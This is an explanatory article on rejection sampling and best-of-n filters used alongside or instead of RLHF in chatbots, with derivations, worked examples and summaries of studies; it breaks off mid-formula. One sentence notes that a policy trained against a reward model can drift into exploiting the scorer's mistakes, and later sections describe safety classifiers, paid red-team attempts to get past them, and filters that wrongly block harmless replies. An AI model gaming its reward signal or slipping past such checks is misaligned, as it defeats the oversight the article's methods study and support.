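# Rejection sampling on top of RLHF in chatbots: lenient filters and strict replacements

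## RLHF, reward models and choosing among sampled replies

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they would prefer, and developers train the language model further to produce replies that the second model rates highly. In chatbots, rejection sampling filters the language model's replies without changing the model. A scoring model rates each reply before the user sees it, and the software discards replies that rate too low. Developers can combine the two methods by applying a lenient filter to a model that RLHF has already made well-behaved. They can also skip RLHF and try to get the same result with a much stricter filter.

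Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. The language model, or policy, writes a complete draft reply, which the user does not see yet. The draft is poor because it mentions light and the atmosphere but then just says it is all physics. A second model, the scorer, takes the question and the draft and outputs a single number, higher for better replies. Here it outputs −1.2, which is below the operator's threshold of 0, so the software discards the draft and runs the policy again. The new draft names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. It scores 2.1, so the software shows it to the user, slightly later than if the first draft had passed.

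### Why one prompt gives many drafts

The retry only makes sense because the policy does not write the same thing twice. A language model assigns probabilities to text and produces a reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The drawn token then becomes part of the text from which the next step starts, so one early difference can send two drafts in quite different directions. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, the probability of the whole reply is the product

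$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

and "policy" is the name for this distribution $\pi$ over replies. Even if the likeliest token had a 95% chance at each of 100 steps, a draft would take the likeliest token every time only about 0.6% of the time.

Operators can change how much the drafts vary. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the token probabilities before each draw, and another, top-p, limits the draw to the most likely tokens that together hold a share $p$ of the probability. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so every draft comes out the same and a filter that rejects the first will reject all the rest.

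### From comparisons to a score

Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, using good question-and-answer examples. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model.

In RLHF, annotators compare replies instead of writing ideal ones, largely because comparing is easier. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) also point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that for qualities such as tone, politeness or harmlessness, there is rarely one correct reply that a model could copy.

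The blue-sky question is Lambert's own example in *Lecture 2*. An annotator sees the Rayleigh answer beside the vague one and marks the Rayleigh answer as better. To learn from many such pairs, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, $r(x,y)$. They then assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons:

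$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When the reward model scores two replies equally, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A reply that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Training minimises $-\log \sigma$ of the chosen reply's score minus the rejected reply's score. This loss is about 0.13 when the chosen reply leads by 2 and about 2.13 when it trails by 2, so most of the correction comes from pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

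A reward model's predictions of human judgement are useful but often wrong. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained an 11-billion-parameter model to pick the preferred reply of two, and it agreed with the human label 73% of the time on summaries and 70% on assistant dialogues. Some of the errors must arise because people disagree with each other, which no model could predict, but a filter built on such a model will sometimes discard the better draft.

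The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the score of every reply to that prompt would not change any of the predictions. The comparisons therefore train the reward model to score the better reply higher, but they don't determine what score makes a reply good enough.

### What RLHF does to the weights

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights, the billions of numbers inside the network. The policy writes replies to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (PPO, proximal policy optimization, in the classic recipe) adjusts the weights so that the tokens of high-scoring replies become more likely. Then the cycle repeats with the adjusted policy. Left unchecked, the process can drift into odd text that exploits the reward model's mistakes, so the objective includes a charge for moving away from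 the starting point:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \; - \; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the instruction-tuned model from the first step, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from it. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over replies drawn from the new policy, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If the new policy makes each of its replies ten times as likely as the reference did, the divergence is $\log 10$, or about 2.3 nats.

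This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. With $\beta = 0.5$, a reply that scores one point above another gains on it by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. The ideal end point of RLHF is thus the old model with its replies reweighted, and it contains nothing that the old model could not have written. Buck (2022), in the comments on *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, used this result to argue that RLHF has more in common with filtering than its critics assume. Sam Marks, in the same discussion, doubted that a trained network would get very close to the ideal distribution, and the formula does describe the target of training rather than its outcome.

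According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still keep the KL penalty as of 2026, but it is disappearing from the training of agents. Lambert's *Lecture 10* lists GLM-5 and the recent Kimi models, all Chinese, among those trained without it. Lambert explains the decline by noting that rewards a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests, are much harder to exploit than a learned reward model. Most chat replies can't be checked this way.

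Lambert shows what this training changes by giving two models the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only learned to continue text, names George W. Bush and then goes on to Jeb Bush, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which went through RLHF and other later training, answers in two sentences and stops. Without RLHF, a filter would have to find good replies among drafts like Llama's or, more realistically, among drafts from a model with only instruction tuning.

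### A fixed bar or the best of a batch

The blue-sky example uses a threshold filter, which accepts any draft whose score reaches a fixed value $t$. If a draft scores lower, the software samples another. The operator also has to decide what the software does when drafts fail repeatedly. It could send a stock refusal, for example, or hand the conversation over to a person.

In best-of-n sampling, the software draws $n$ drafts, scores them all and shows the highest-scoring one, even if that score is low. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe it as widespread in practice, and Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often rely on related techniques.

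A threshold filter compares each draft's score with a fixed bar, while best-of-n compares the drafts with each other. If three drafts score −3, −2.5 and −1, best-of-3 shows the one that scored −1, while a filter with its bar at 0 shows none of them. If they score 1, 2 and 4 in that order, the filter shows the first and never draws the others, while best-of-3 shows the one that scored 4. Best-of-n therefore always returns a reply, even when every draft is bad, and a threshold filter can miss a much better reply because it stops at the first acceptable one.

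An absolute standard requires scores that mean the same thing across prompts, which a reward model trained on pairs does not guarantee. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) addressed this by collecting data in which annotators could also reject every reply, an "outside option" borrowed from economists' models of consumer choice. If the outside option has a score of zero, a reply's score is the log-odds that an annotator would choose it over rejecting everything, and a positive score means the reply is acceptable. The standard varies with the prompt, since people forgive small errors in a creative piece that they would not forgive in a factual answer.

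With such a scorer, the two rules can work together. Rho and Lee split the budget of drafts into small batches, take the best of each batch, and stop as soon as one meets the threshold. If none does, the system can pass the customer to a human agent. Tuned for reliability, this method cut false acceptances (replies shown despite falling short of the minimum standard) by 70% compared with plain best-of-n. Tuned for speed, it ran 22% faster on average. With plain best-of-n, false acceptances more than doubled as $n$ went from 1 to 32, presumably because each extra draft is another chance for a bad reply to get too high a score. The speed result comes from a test on the sentiment of film reviews, which is far from a chatbot with real users, but the distinction between better and good enough applies in both settings. A safety classifier trained on replies labelled harmful or harmless has an absolute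 standard from the start, so it is better suited to a threshold.

### Three procedures with one name

"Rejection sampling" is a confusing phrase in this field, because researchers use it for three different procedures.

In statistics it is an exact method for drawing from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. Liu, Zhao and colleagues apply it to the ideal RLHF policy $\pi^*$. They draw a reply from the reference model and keep it with probability

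$$e^{\,(r(x,y) - r_{\max})/\beta},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the candidates. The top reply always survives, and with $\beta = 0.5$ a reply one point below it survives about 13.5% of the time. Given unlimited drafts, the survivors follow $\pi^*$. So a filter with the right random acceptance rule could in principle deliver exactly what RLHF aims at, with no change to the weights, and the catch is the number of drafts. (In practice nobody knows $r_{\max}$ either; the team estimated the acceptance probability from 64 sampled replies.) A threshold filter is an exact sampler too, for a simpler target: the policy's own distribution, cut down to the replies that score at least $t$.

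As $\beta$ approaches zero, the method keeps only the highest-scoring reply and becomes best-of-n. Liu, Zhao and colleagues observe that RLHF papers have usually used "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-n, and they object that it relies too heavily on the reward model. From here on, "rejection sampling" means selecting among drafts while the chatbot is in use, whether by a threshold or by best-of-n.

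The remaining procedure uses selection to make training data. Developers generate several replies to each of many prompts, score them, keep the best and fine-tune the model on those. Lambert lists Llama 2 Chat among the well-known systems that used it. Here too, developers choose between relative and absolute standards. In Lambert's worked example, with five prompts and four replies each, keeping the best reply per prompt gives one example for every prompt. Keeping the five best overall takes two replies from one prompt and none from another, whose best reply scored only 0.6. *Improving Large Vision and Language Models* (2025) admits preferred replies to the training data only if they score at least 0.85. Fine-tuning on selected replies changes the weights, so the finished chatbot can answer with a single draft, whereas selection during use leaves the weights unchanged and must be repeated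 for the next user.

### Backstop and replacement

A backstop is a lenient threshold filter that catches the occasional bad reply from a model that already behaves well. A replacement uses strict selection to produce good behaviour from a model without RLHF. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) allows for both uses, describing such methods as an alternative or a complement to reinforcement learning.

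A filter that replaces RLHF has to be much stricter than one that serves as a backstop. Erik Jenner, commenting on Buck's post, wondered whether filtering only seems safer than RLHF because people almost never filter hard enough to please raters as much as a fine-tuned model does. He guessed that filtering that hard would take too much computation. If he is right, filters seem safe because people have used them as backstops, and it would be a mistake to assume that replacements are equally safe.

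RLHF is expensive before launch. It needs human comparisons, for which Lambert mentions data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million that open research groups could not afford, and a training run that involves the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and usually a fourth network that estimates future reward. After launch, each request needs only one draft. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, by Sun, Haider and colleagues, presents selection as a way to avoid that complex training stage, but the chatbot must then generate and score extra drafts for every request. A chatbot that answers a million requests a day with best-of-16 writes sixteen million drafts a day.

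A developer who replaces RLHF with a method that selects replies for human preferences avoids the reinforcement learning run, but still needs a reward model and the comparisons to train it. The developer also gains some flexibility, because changing the threshold or the scorer doesn't require retraining the policy.

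## What an acceptance threshold does to the replies and to the cost

A lenient backstop and a strict replacement use the same sampling loop but differ in how often a draft passes. This probability, the acceptance rate, determines how many drafts the policy has to write and how much the replies differ from what it would write without a filter.

### From the acceptance rate to the filtered replies

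Take one prompt $x$ and a threshold $t$. Let $c(x,y)$ be the probability that the filter accepts draft $y$, which is 1 if the score reaches $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. The acceptance rate is then

$$a(x) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, c(x,y).$$

A given reply can reach the user as the first draft, with probability $\pi(y \mid x)\,c(x,y)$. It can also come second, after one failure, with probability $(1-a)\,\pi(y \mid x)\,c(x,y)$, or third after two failures, and so on. Adding up all the ways gives the filtered distribution:

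$$\pi_t(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)\,c(x,y)\,\big[1 + (1-a) + (1-a)^2 + \ldots\big] = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,c(x,y)}{a(x)}.$$

So the filter removes the drafts that fall short and makes all the others more likely by the same factor, $1/a$. If one acceptable reply was three times as likely as another before filtering, it still is afterwards. Even a bad reply that the scorer badly overrates can't become more than $1/a$ times as likely as it was.

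The same series gives the expected number of drafts per reply. The first $k$ drafts all fail with probability $(1-a)^k$, and summing these probabilities from $k=0$ gives $1/a$. An acceptance rate of 50% means two drafts per reply on average, and a rate of 1% means a hundred.

The KL divergence is just as simple. Every reply that survives is exactly $1/a$ times as likely as before, so the average log ratio is

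$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi) = \ln \frac{1}{a} = -\ln a.$$

The expected number of drafts per reply is $e$ raised to the KL divergence. Moving the policy by 1 nat takes 2.7 drafts, 3 nats takes 20, and 10 nats takes about 22,000. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) use a related quantity called coverage, the ratio of new to old probability averaged over the new policy's replies. For a threshold filter, coverage also equals $1/a$. The number of drafts in their guarantees is proportional to the largest coverage any policy could have.

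### A worked example

Suppose that the scores of drafts from an untrained policy, meaning one without RLHF, follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written $N(0,1)$. RLHF raises the mean to 2 without changing the spread, so the trained policy's scores follow $N(2,1)$. Real scores are messier, but the ideal RLHF solution would produce exactly this shift with $\beta = 0.5$, because it reweights $N(0,1)$ by $e^{r/\beta}$.

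For the untrained policy, the mean score of the drafts that pass a threshold $t$ is $\varphi(t)/(1-\Phi(t))$, where $\varphi(t)$ is the height of the normal curve at $t$ and $1-\Phi(t)$ is the area under the curve to the right of $t$, which equals $a$. The same formula applies to the trained policy, with everything shifted up by 2.

| Policy | Threshold | Acceptance rate | Expected drafts | Mean score shown | KL from the unfiltered policy |
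|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0 | 97.7% | 1.02 | 2.06 | 0.02 nats |
| Untrained | 0 | 50% | 2 | 0.80 | 0.69 nats |
| Untrained | 1.57 | 5.8% | 17 | 2.0 | 2.85 nats |
| Untrained | 3.76 | 0.0084% | about 12,000 | 4.0 | 9.4 nats |

On the trained policy, a threshold of 0 removes the one draft in 44 that scores below 0, which adds almost no computation and barely changes the mean score. On the untrained policy, the same threshold rejects half of all drafts but raises the mean only to 0.8. To match the trained policy's mean of 2, the operator has to raise the threshold to about 1.57 and generate 17 drafts per reply.

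A request takes 17 drafts on average, but half of all requests finish within 12, and one in a hundred needs more than 77.

Raising the mean from 2 to 4 multiplies the number of drafts needed by about 700, because the tail of a normal distribution thins out faster and faster. The trained policy reaches a mean of 4 with a threshold of 3.57, which takes only 17 drafts. An operator who already has a trained model can therefore reach with a few drafts a mean that would be impractical without the training.

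At the same mean score, the untrained policy filtered at 1.57 is better than the trained policy at avoiding mediocre replies but much worse at producing excellent ones. It never shows a reply that scores below 1.57, while a third of the trained policy's replies do. But only about 2% of its replies score above 3, compared with 16% of the trained policy's. Filtering also diverges more from the original untrained policy, by 2.85 nats compared with 2 for training. Some gap is unavoidable, because the RLHF solution is by construction the policy with the smallest divergence for its average score.

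The operator would need the random acceptance rule from statistics to make the untrained policy reproduce the whole range of the trained policy's scores. This rule accepts a draft with probability $w/M$, where $w$ is how many times more likely the trained policy is than the untrained one to write it, and $M$ is a constant chosen in advance. The probability can't exceed 1, so drafts with $w$ above $M$ are accepted less often than they should be. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes the resulting trade-off, in which a larger $M$ reduces this bias but requires more drafts.

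In the example, $w = e^{2s-2}$ for a draft with score $s$. Because $w$ grows without limit as $s$ rises, no $M$ is large enough for a perfect copy. With $M = 403$, the sampler misses 1% of the trained policy's distribution and needs about 407 drafts per reply, more than it takes to match only the mean score. With $M = 20$, it needs about 25 drafts but misses 18% of the distribution, all of it among the highest-scoring replies.

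Any method of selecting among independent drafts, however clever, needs at least about $M$ drafts in the worst case. Yu, Di and colleagues (2025) build on this result in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*. In their method, the software adds a high-scoring draft to the model's input so that later drafts resemble it, which means the drafts are no longer independent. They prove that this can need fewer drafts if the model is a blend of several styles of answering and one of those styles is more likely than the blend to produce the best answer.

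### The same quantities for best-of-n

Best-of-n has no threshold, but its divergence has a similar formula. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's drafts that a given draft outscores. For a single draft, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ drafts has $u$ below some value $v$ only if all $n$ do, which happens with probability $v^n$, so the density of $u$ for the winner is $n u^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives

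$$\ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This is about 1.8 nats for $n = 16$ and about 3.2 for $n = 64$. Quadrupling the number of drafts adds only 1.3 nats.

This expression is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, though researchers used it for years as the exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely replies, one better than the other. However many drafts the software takes, the better reply's probability can only rise from 50% to nearly 100%. The divergence therefore never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, while the expression keeps growing with $n$.

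The derivation above does not hold in this case because it assumes that no two drafts tie. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula's error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the policy's most likely reply. If that probability is one in a million, the formula for $n = 16$ is off by less than 0.0005 nats. For a question with one obvious short answer, the formula can give a value that is far too high.

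*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound in a different way and adds bounds for other measures of divergence. One of these measures averages over the old policy's replies instead of the new one's. Its bound for best-of-n is $n - 1 - \ln n$, or about 12 nats for $n = 16$. For a threshold filter, this divergence is infinite because the filter gives zero probability to replies that the old policy could write, while best-of-n only makes them rare.

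In the worked example, the untrained policy needs best-of-27 to reach a mean score of 2, at a divergence of about 2.3 nats. The threshold filter reaches the same mean with fewer drafts, 17 on average, but moves the policy further from where it started, to a divergence of 2.85 nats. The ideal RLHF policy reaches it with a divergence of 2 nats. How close best-of-n comes to RLHF depends on how the scores are distributed. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) reports that the two can coincide exactly when the scores follow a suitably shifted exponential distribution, and only when no single reply has a noticeable probability.

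Stopping early also reduces the number of drafts needed with real language and reward models. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) found that choosing after each draft whether to continue gave the same reward as best-of-n with 15–35% fewer drafts on average.

If the operator knows the distribution of scores, the best stopping rule is a fixed threshold, set where the expected gain from one more draft equals its cost. For the untrained policy, a threshold of 1.57 is right if the operator considers another draft worthwhile for an expected gain of as little as 0.025 points. At a threshold of 3.76 the expected gain is 0.00002 points, so the cost of a draft would have to be close to zero.

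The drawback is waiting time, since the software can generate 27 drafts side by side, whereas a filter that checks each draft before requesting the next may make the user wait for 17 in a row. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, consider generating drafts one at a time impractical for chat services that handle many requests at once. They propose at most two batches. The software checks the first batch's best score and how long it took, then generates a second only if the expected improvement justifies the delay. It accepts a lower score when the server is slow. In simulations, this method matched the reward of plain best-of-n with a lower combined penalty for drafts and delay.

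A strict threshold can also eliminate nearly all of the saving. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared best-of-20 with rejection sampling of whole replies on two 7-billion-parameter models. On Mistral, rejection sampling averaged 15.4 drafts per reply and took a quarter less time than best-of-20, though its replies scored lower (7.19 against 7.61). On Llama, it averaged 19.95 drafts and took only 4% less time. An average that close to 20 suggests that the sampler was capped at 20 drafts and reached the cap on nearly every prompt.

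Their method accepts or rejects short segments of a reply instead of waiting for the full reply, which cuts the time by roughly 70%. A higher target score still requires more model calls. At their usual settings for Llama, raising the target from 8 to 9 increased the calls per reply from about 640 to 960.

### Why the average acceptance rate misleads

The number of drafts needed to meet a threshold varies from prompt to prompt. *BEACON* (2025), another method for deciding when to stop drawing, gives three examples. Drafts answering "What is 2 + 2?" score about 0.95 every time. Drafts that attempt a simple proof of Fermat's Last Theorem score about −2 every time. When the task is to simplify $\sqrt{242}$, the first drafts may be wrong and score −1.5, and a later one gets it right and scores 0.95. With a threshold of 0, the addition prompt would get an accepted draft at once, the square root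 prompt would get one after a few tries, and the proof prompt might never get one.

Now suppose that 99% of a chatbot's prompts have an acceptance rate of 0.99 and the remaining 1% have a rate of 0.001. The mean acceptance rate is 0.98, which seems to imply 1.02 drafts per request. The true figure is

$$0.99 \times \frac{1}{0.99} + 0.01 \times \frac{1}{0.001} = 1 + 10 = 11.$$

One prompt in a hundred uses ten of every eleven drafts. The average of $1/a$, where $a$ is a prompt's acceptance rate, is never smaller than 1 divided by the average of $a$, and a few very small values of $a$ can make it much larger. The divergence also varies, from 0.01 nats on the easy prompts to 6.9 on the hard ones. A filter that looks lenient in the aggregate statistics can therefore be extremely strict on particular prompts.

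The expected number of drafts can exceed eleven. If acceptance rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, half of all drafts would pass, but the expected number of drafts would be infinite. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a program checks each answer and the model keeps trying until one is correct. The expected number of attempts diverges if enough problems have a success rate close to zero, and the paper cites measurements on several models and datasets in which this was the more common case. The same arithmetic applies to chat prompts under a lenient safety filter, but whether enough of them have acceptance rates close to zero is an open question.

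Their remedy is to limit the attempts on each problem, move on to the next and come back later, since a failure is evidence that the problem is hard. In the example with two kinds of prompt, the probability that a prompt is one of the hard ones is about 50% after one rejected draft. After two, it is 99%, and the next draft has only about a 1% chance of passing.

A chatbot can't postpone a user's question, so it needs a cap on attempts and something to show when it reaches the cap. A cap of four drafts reduces the expected number per request from 11 to 1.04. About 1% of requests then end without an acceptable draft, and nearly all of those would have taken about a thousand drafts without the cap.

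### An early experiment with toxic text

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) put such a filter on a language model at DeepMind, before chatbots with RLHF were in wide use. The model had 1.4 billion parameters and only continued text. It had not been trained with RLHF, so the filter was closer to a replacement for RLHF than to a backstop.

They describe a threshold filter with a safeguard against endless loops. With scores arranged so that higher is better, the acceptance probability is

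$$c(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r(x,y) \ge t, \\ \varepsilon & \text{if } r(x,y) < t. \end{cases}$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ is a minimum acceptance probability, so a draft below the threshold is still accepted with probability $\varepsilon$. The overall acceptance rate becomes $a + \varepsilon(1-a)$, and the expected number of drafts can't exceed $1/\varepsilon$. For the hard prompts above, with $a = 0.001$, setting $\varepsilon = 0.01$ would reduce the expected number of drafts from 1,000 to 91, but about 91% of the replies shown would have failed the threshold. A much smaller $\varepsilon$ lets through fewer failures but does little to prevent long runs of rejected drafts. As Welbl and colleagues note, $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ could mean a hundred million drafts for some prompts.

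For the toxicity tests, they therefore capped the number of continuations at four. A separate classifier, trained on online comments, estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic. The software accepted the first one with an estimate below 0.01 (a score above 0.99, if the score is the probability of being harmless). If none passed, it returned the one with the lowest estimate.

They compared this with filtering toxic documents out of the training data and training a new model on the rest. The strictest version kept 22% of the documents. They measured toxicity with Perspective API, a different classifier from the one in the filter. The table gives the probability that at least one of 25 continuations was rated more likely toxic than not.

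| Model | No prompt | Toxic prompt | Non-toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Test-time filter, up to 4 drafts | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Strictest training-data filter | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

By this measure, filtering up to four drafts with a classifier worked better than retraining on a much smaller dataset, and combining the two worked better still on prompted text. The filter was weakest on toxic prompts, where one would expect it to run out of attempts because the policy produces acceptable continuations least often.

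Welbl and colleagues also studied how the filter affects the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The usual measure is loss per token, the average of $-\ln$ of the probability that the model gives to each token of a real document. For the version with $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, they calculated upper bounds on how much the filter raises this loss on Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors and about four ethnic groups in the United States. The cut-off is the highest probability of toxicity at which the filter always accepts a text.

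| Cut-off | Upper bound on the rise in loss per token, across the six groups |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 to 0.30 |

The unfiltered model's loss on the sentences about actors was about 3.4, so even the bottom row looks modest, and the groups don't differ much. Welbl and colleagues warn against taking comfort from this. A filter with minimum acceptance probability $\varepsilon$ never makes any document less than $\varepsilon$ times as likely as before. For a document of $n$ tokens, the loss per token can therefore rise by at most

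$$\frac{-\ln \varepsilon}{n},$$

whatever the classifier does. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ the numerator is 18.4, and a document of 100 tokens gains at most 0.18 per token.

Their example is a classifier that marks every text mentioning female actors as toxic. A chatbot behind that filter would almost never mention them, yet the loss would hardly change, because the penalty applies once per document and the measure averages it over all the tokens. The same arithmetic makes the bottom row of the table look less harmless. If the Wikipedia sentences averaged 25 tokens, a bound of 0.30 would mean that about four in ten of them fell below the threshold. So a small rise in loss doesn't show that a filter is unbiased, although a large rise can reveal bias.

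The study's clearest evidence of bias comes from the models trained on filtered data, and it doesn't automatically apply to filters on replies. Those models lost more ability on text about women than on text about men, more on text about marginalised ethnic groups than on text about European Americans, and more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in White-aligned English. The model trained on the most strictly filtered data also became worse in general, with a loss close to that of a model a third of its size. A filter on replies doesn't change the weights, so it can't damage the model in that way, but it can still keep the same topics and dialects from reaching the user if its classifier has the same biases.

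The human ratings are another reason for caution about very strict filtering. At least three people judged each sampled continuation, and their ratings also showed that the interventions made the text less toxic. But most of the continuations that Perspective API still scored above 0.75 after strong filtering were false alarms. A model with both filters produced a description of a Belgian-style ale that scored 0.90 and an advertisement for double bass lessons that scored 0.95.

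Other errors followed a pattern. The word "gay" appeared in 4% of the original model's continuations that the classifier rated as probably toxic, compared with 30% of those from the model with the strictest training-data filter. One of the researchers read 50 random continuations to estimate roughly how many such ratings were mistaken; 32% seemed to be false positives and another 34% were unclear.

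The classifier that measured the results made these errors. The raters judged the text that the models produced, not the drafts that the test-time filter discarded, so the number of harmless continuations that the filter rejected at its cut-off of 0.01 is unknown.

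## A lenient filter behind an RLHF-trained chatbot

Nearly every draft that reaches a filter behind a well-trained chatbot is fine. Most of the filter's mistakes are therefore rejections of good replies, and how the operator handles rejected drafts mainly affects people who asked ordinary questions. The same filter gives very different results in the rare conversation where most drafts are bad.

### What the scorer reads

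The scorer in the blue-sky example used both the question and the draft, but operators can also use a scorer that checks only one of them. A scorer that checks only the user's prompt can reject it before the model generates a reply, with almost no delay for the user. But without a reply to check, it may reject a risky question that a model with RLHF might have answered sensibly. A scorer that checks only the reply lacks context. For example, "Yes, you can take them together" could be good or dangerous advice, depending on which two medicines the user asked about.

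*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first used one classifier of each kind. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the conversation. They set both systems' thresholds so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of queries and the older pair 0.073%. The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the pair because a larger model had to read the replies.

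Testers whom Anthropic paid to get around the filters found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier and 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older pair. The exchange classifier's rate is about half as high, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally robust, 2 or fewer of the 15 weaknesses would by chance be in the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time.

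Sometimes the scorer also reads text that the user didn't type. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks on Fable models cover stored memory, search results and files, so an attached document can trigger a block even if the question is harmless.

A filter needs the least extra compute when it reads the policy's activations, the thousands of numbers the network already computes at every layer while writing a token. A linear probe multiplies these by fixed weights and adds them up to get a score. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

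### Scoring the whole reply or scoring as it appears

In the simplest arrangement, the filter scores a draft once it is complete, so the user sees nothing while the model writes. At 80 tokens per second, a 400-token reply takes five seconds. If the filter rejects it and the model writes another of the same length, the user waits ten seconds.

LaMDA, a chatbot that Google described in 2022, worked this way. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, explain that the model wrote several candidate replies and the software dropped every candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It then ranked the rest by

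$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

and showed the one at the top. The design thus combined a threshold filter for safety with best-of-n for quality. A rejection did not make the user wait longer, because the other candidates already existed. The ranking needed more than one criterion because bland replies do well on sensibleness. A trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70% on it.

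LaMDA also scored its own drafts. After writing a reply, it computed the probability of each rating as the next piece of text. It had already processed the conversation and the reply, so scoring took only a few extra tokens. For the safety ratings, crowdworkers labelled 48,000 turns of dialogue, and a reply counted as safe if at least two of three raters found no violation of each safety objective.

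Google trained LaMDA without RLHF. It used the same scorers that filter the chatbot's replies to cut 2.5 million turns of dialogue down to 800,000 high-scoring ones, and fine-tuned the model on those. The filter was therefore likely to miss the kinds of bad reply that the scorers had already let into the training data. LaMDA's replies were safer than those of the model without fine-tuning, but still much less safe than the crowdworkers' own. The main comparison tests filtering and fine-tuning together, so it does not show how much the filter contributed.

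Chatbots today usually stream their replies, showing the text while the model is still writing. Streaming removes most of the wait, but the scorer then has to judge an unfinished reply. In the system of Sharma and colleagues, the output classifier predicts after every token whether the complete reply will be harmful, and the software stops the stream as soon as the prediction crosses the threshold. With scores arranged so that higher is better, the user receives the whole reply only if

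$$\min_k \, r(x, y_{\le k}) \ge t,$$

where $y_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the reply. The lowest score at any point decides the outcome, so every additional check is another chance for a false alarm. If each of 400 checks had an independent 0.01% chance of wrongly stopping a good reply, the filter would stop about 4% of good replies. Scores at neighbouring tokens move together, so the real increase is smaller, but an operator still can't take a threshold that works for complete replies and apply it at every token.

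Training such a scorer is harder too, because each label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two replies open with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them goes on to something harmful. Ordinary training pushes the prediction towards 50% throughout the shared paragraph, although there is nothing wrong with it. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this in their probe by giving position $k$ in the text the weight

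$$w_k = \frac{e^{\bar z_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\bar z_j/\tau}}.$$

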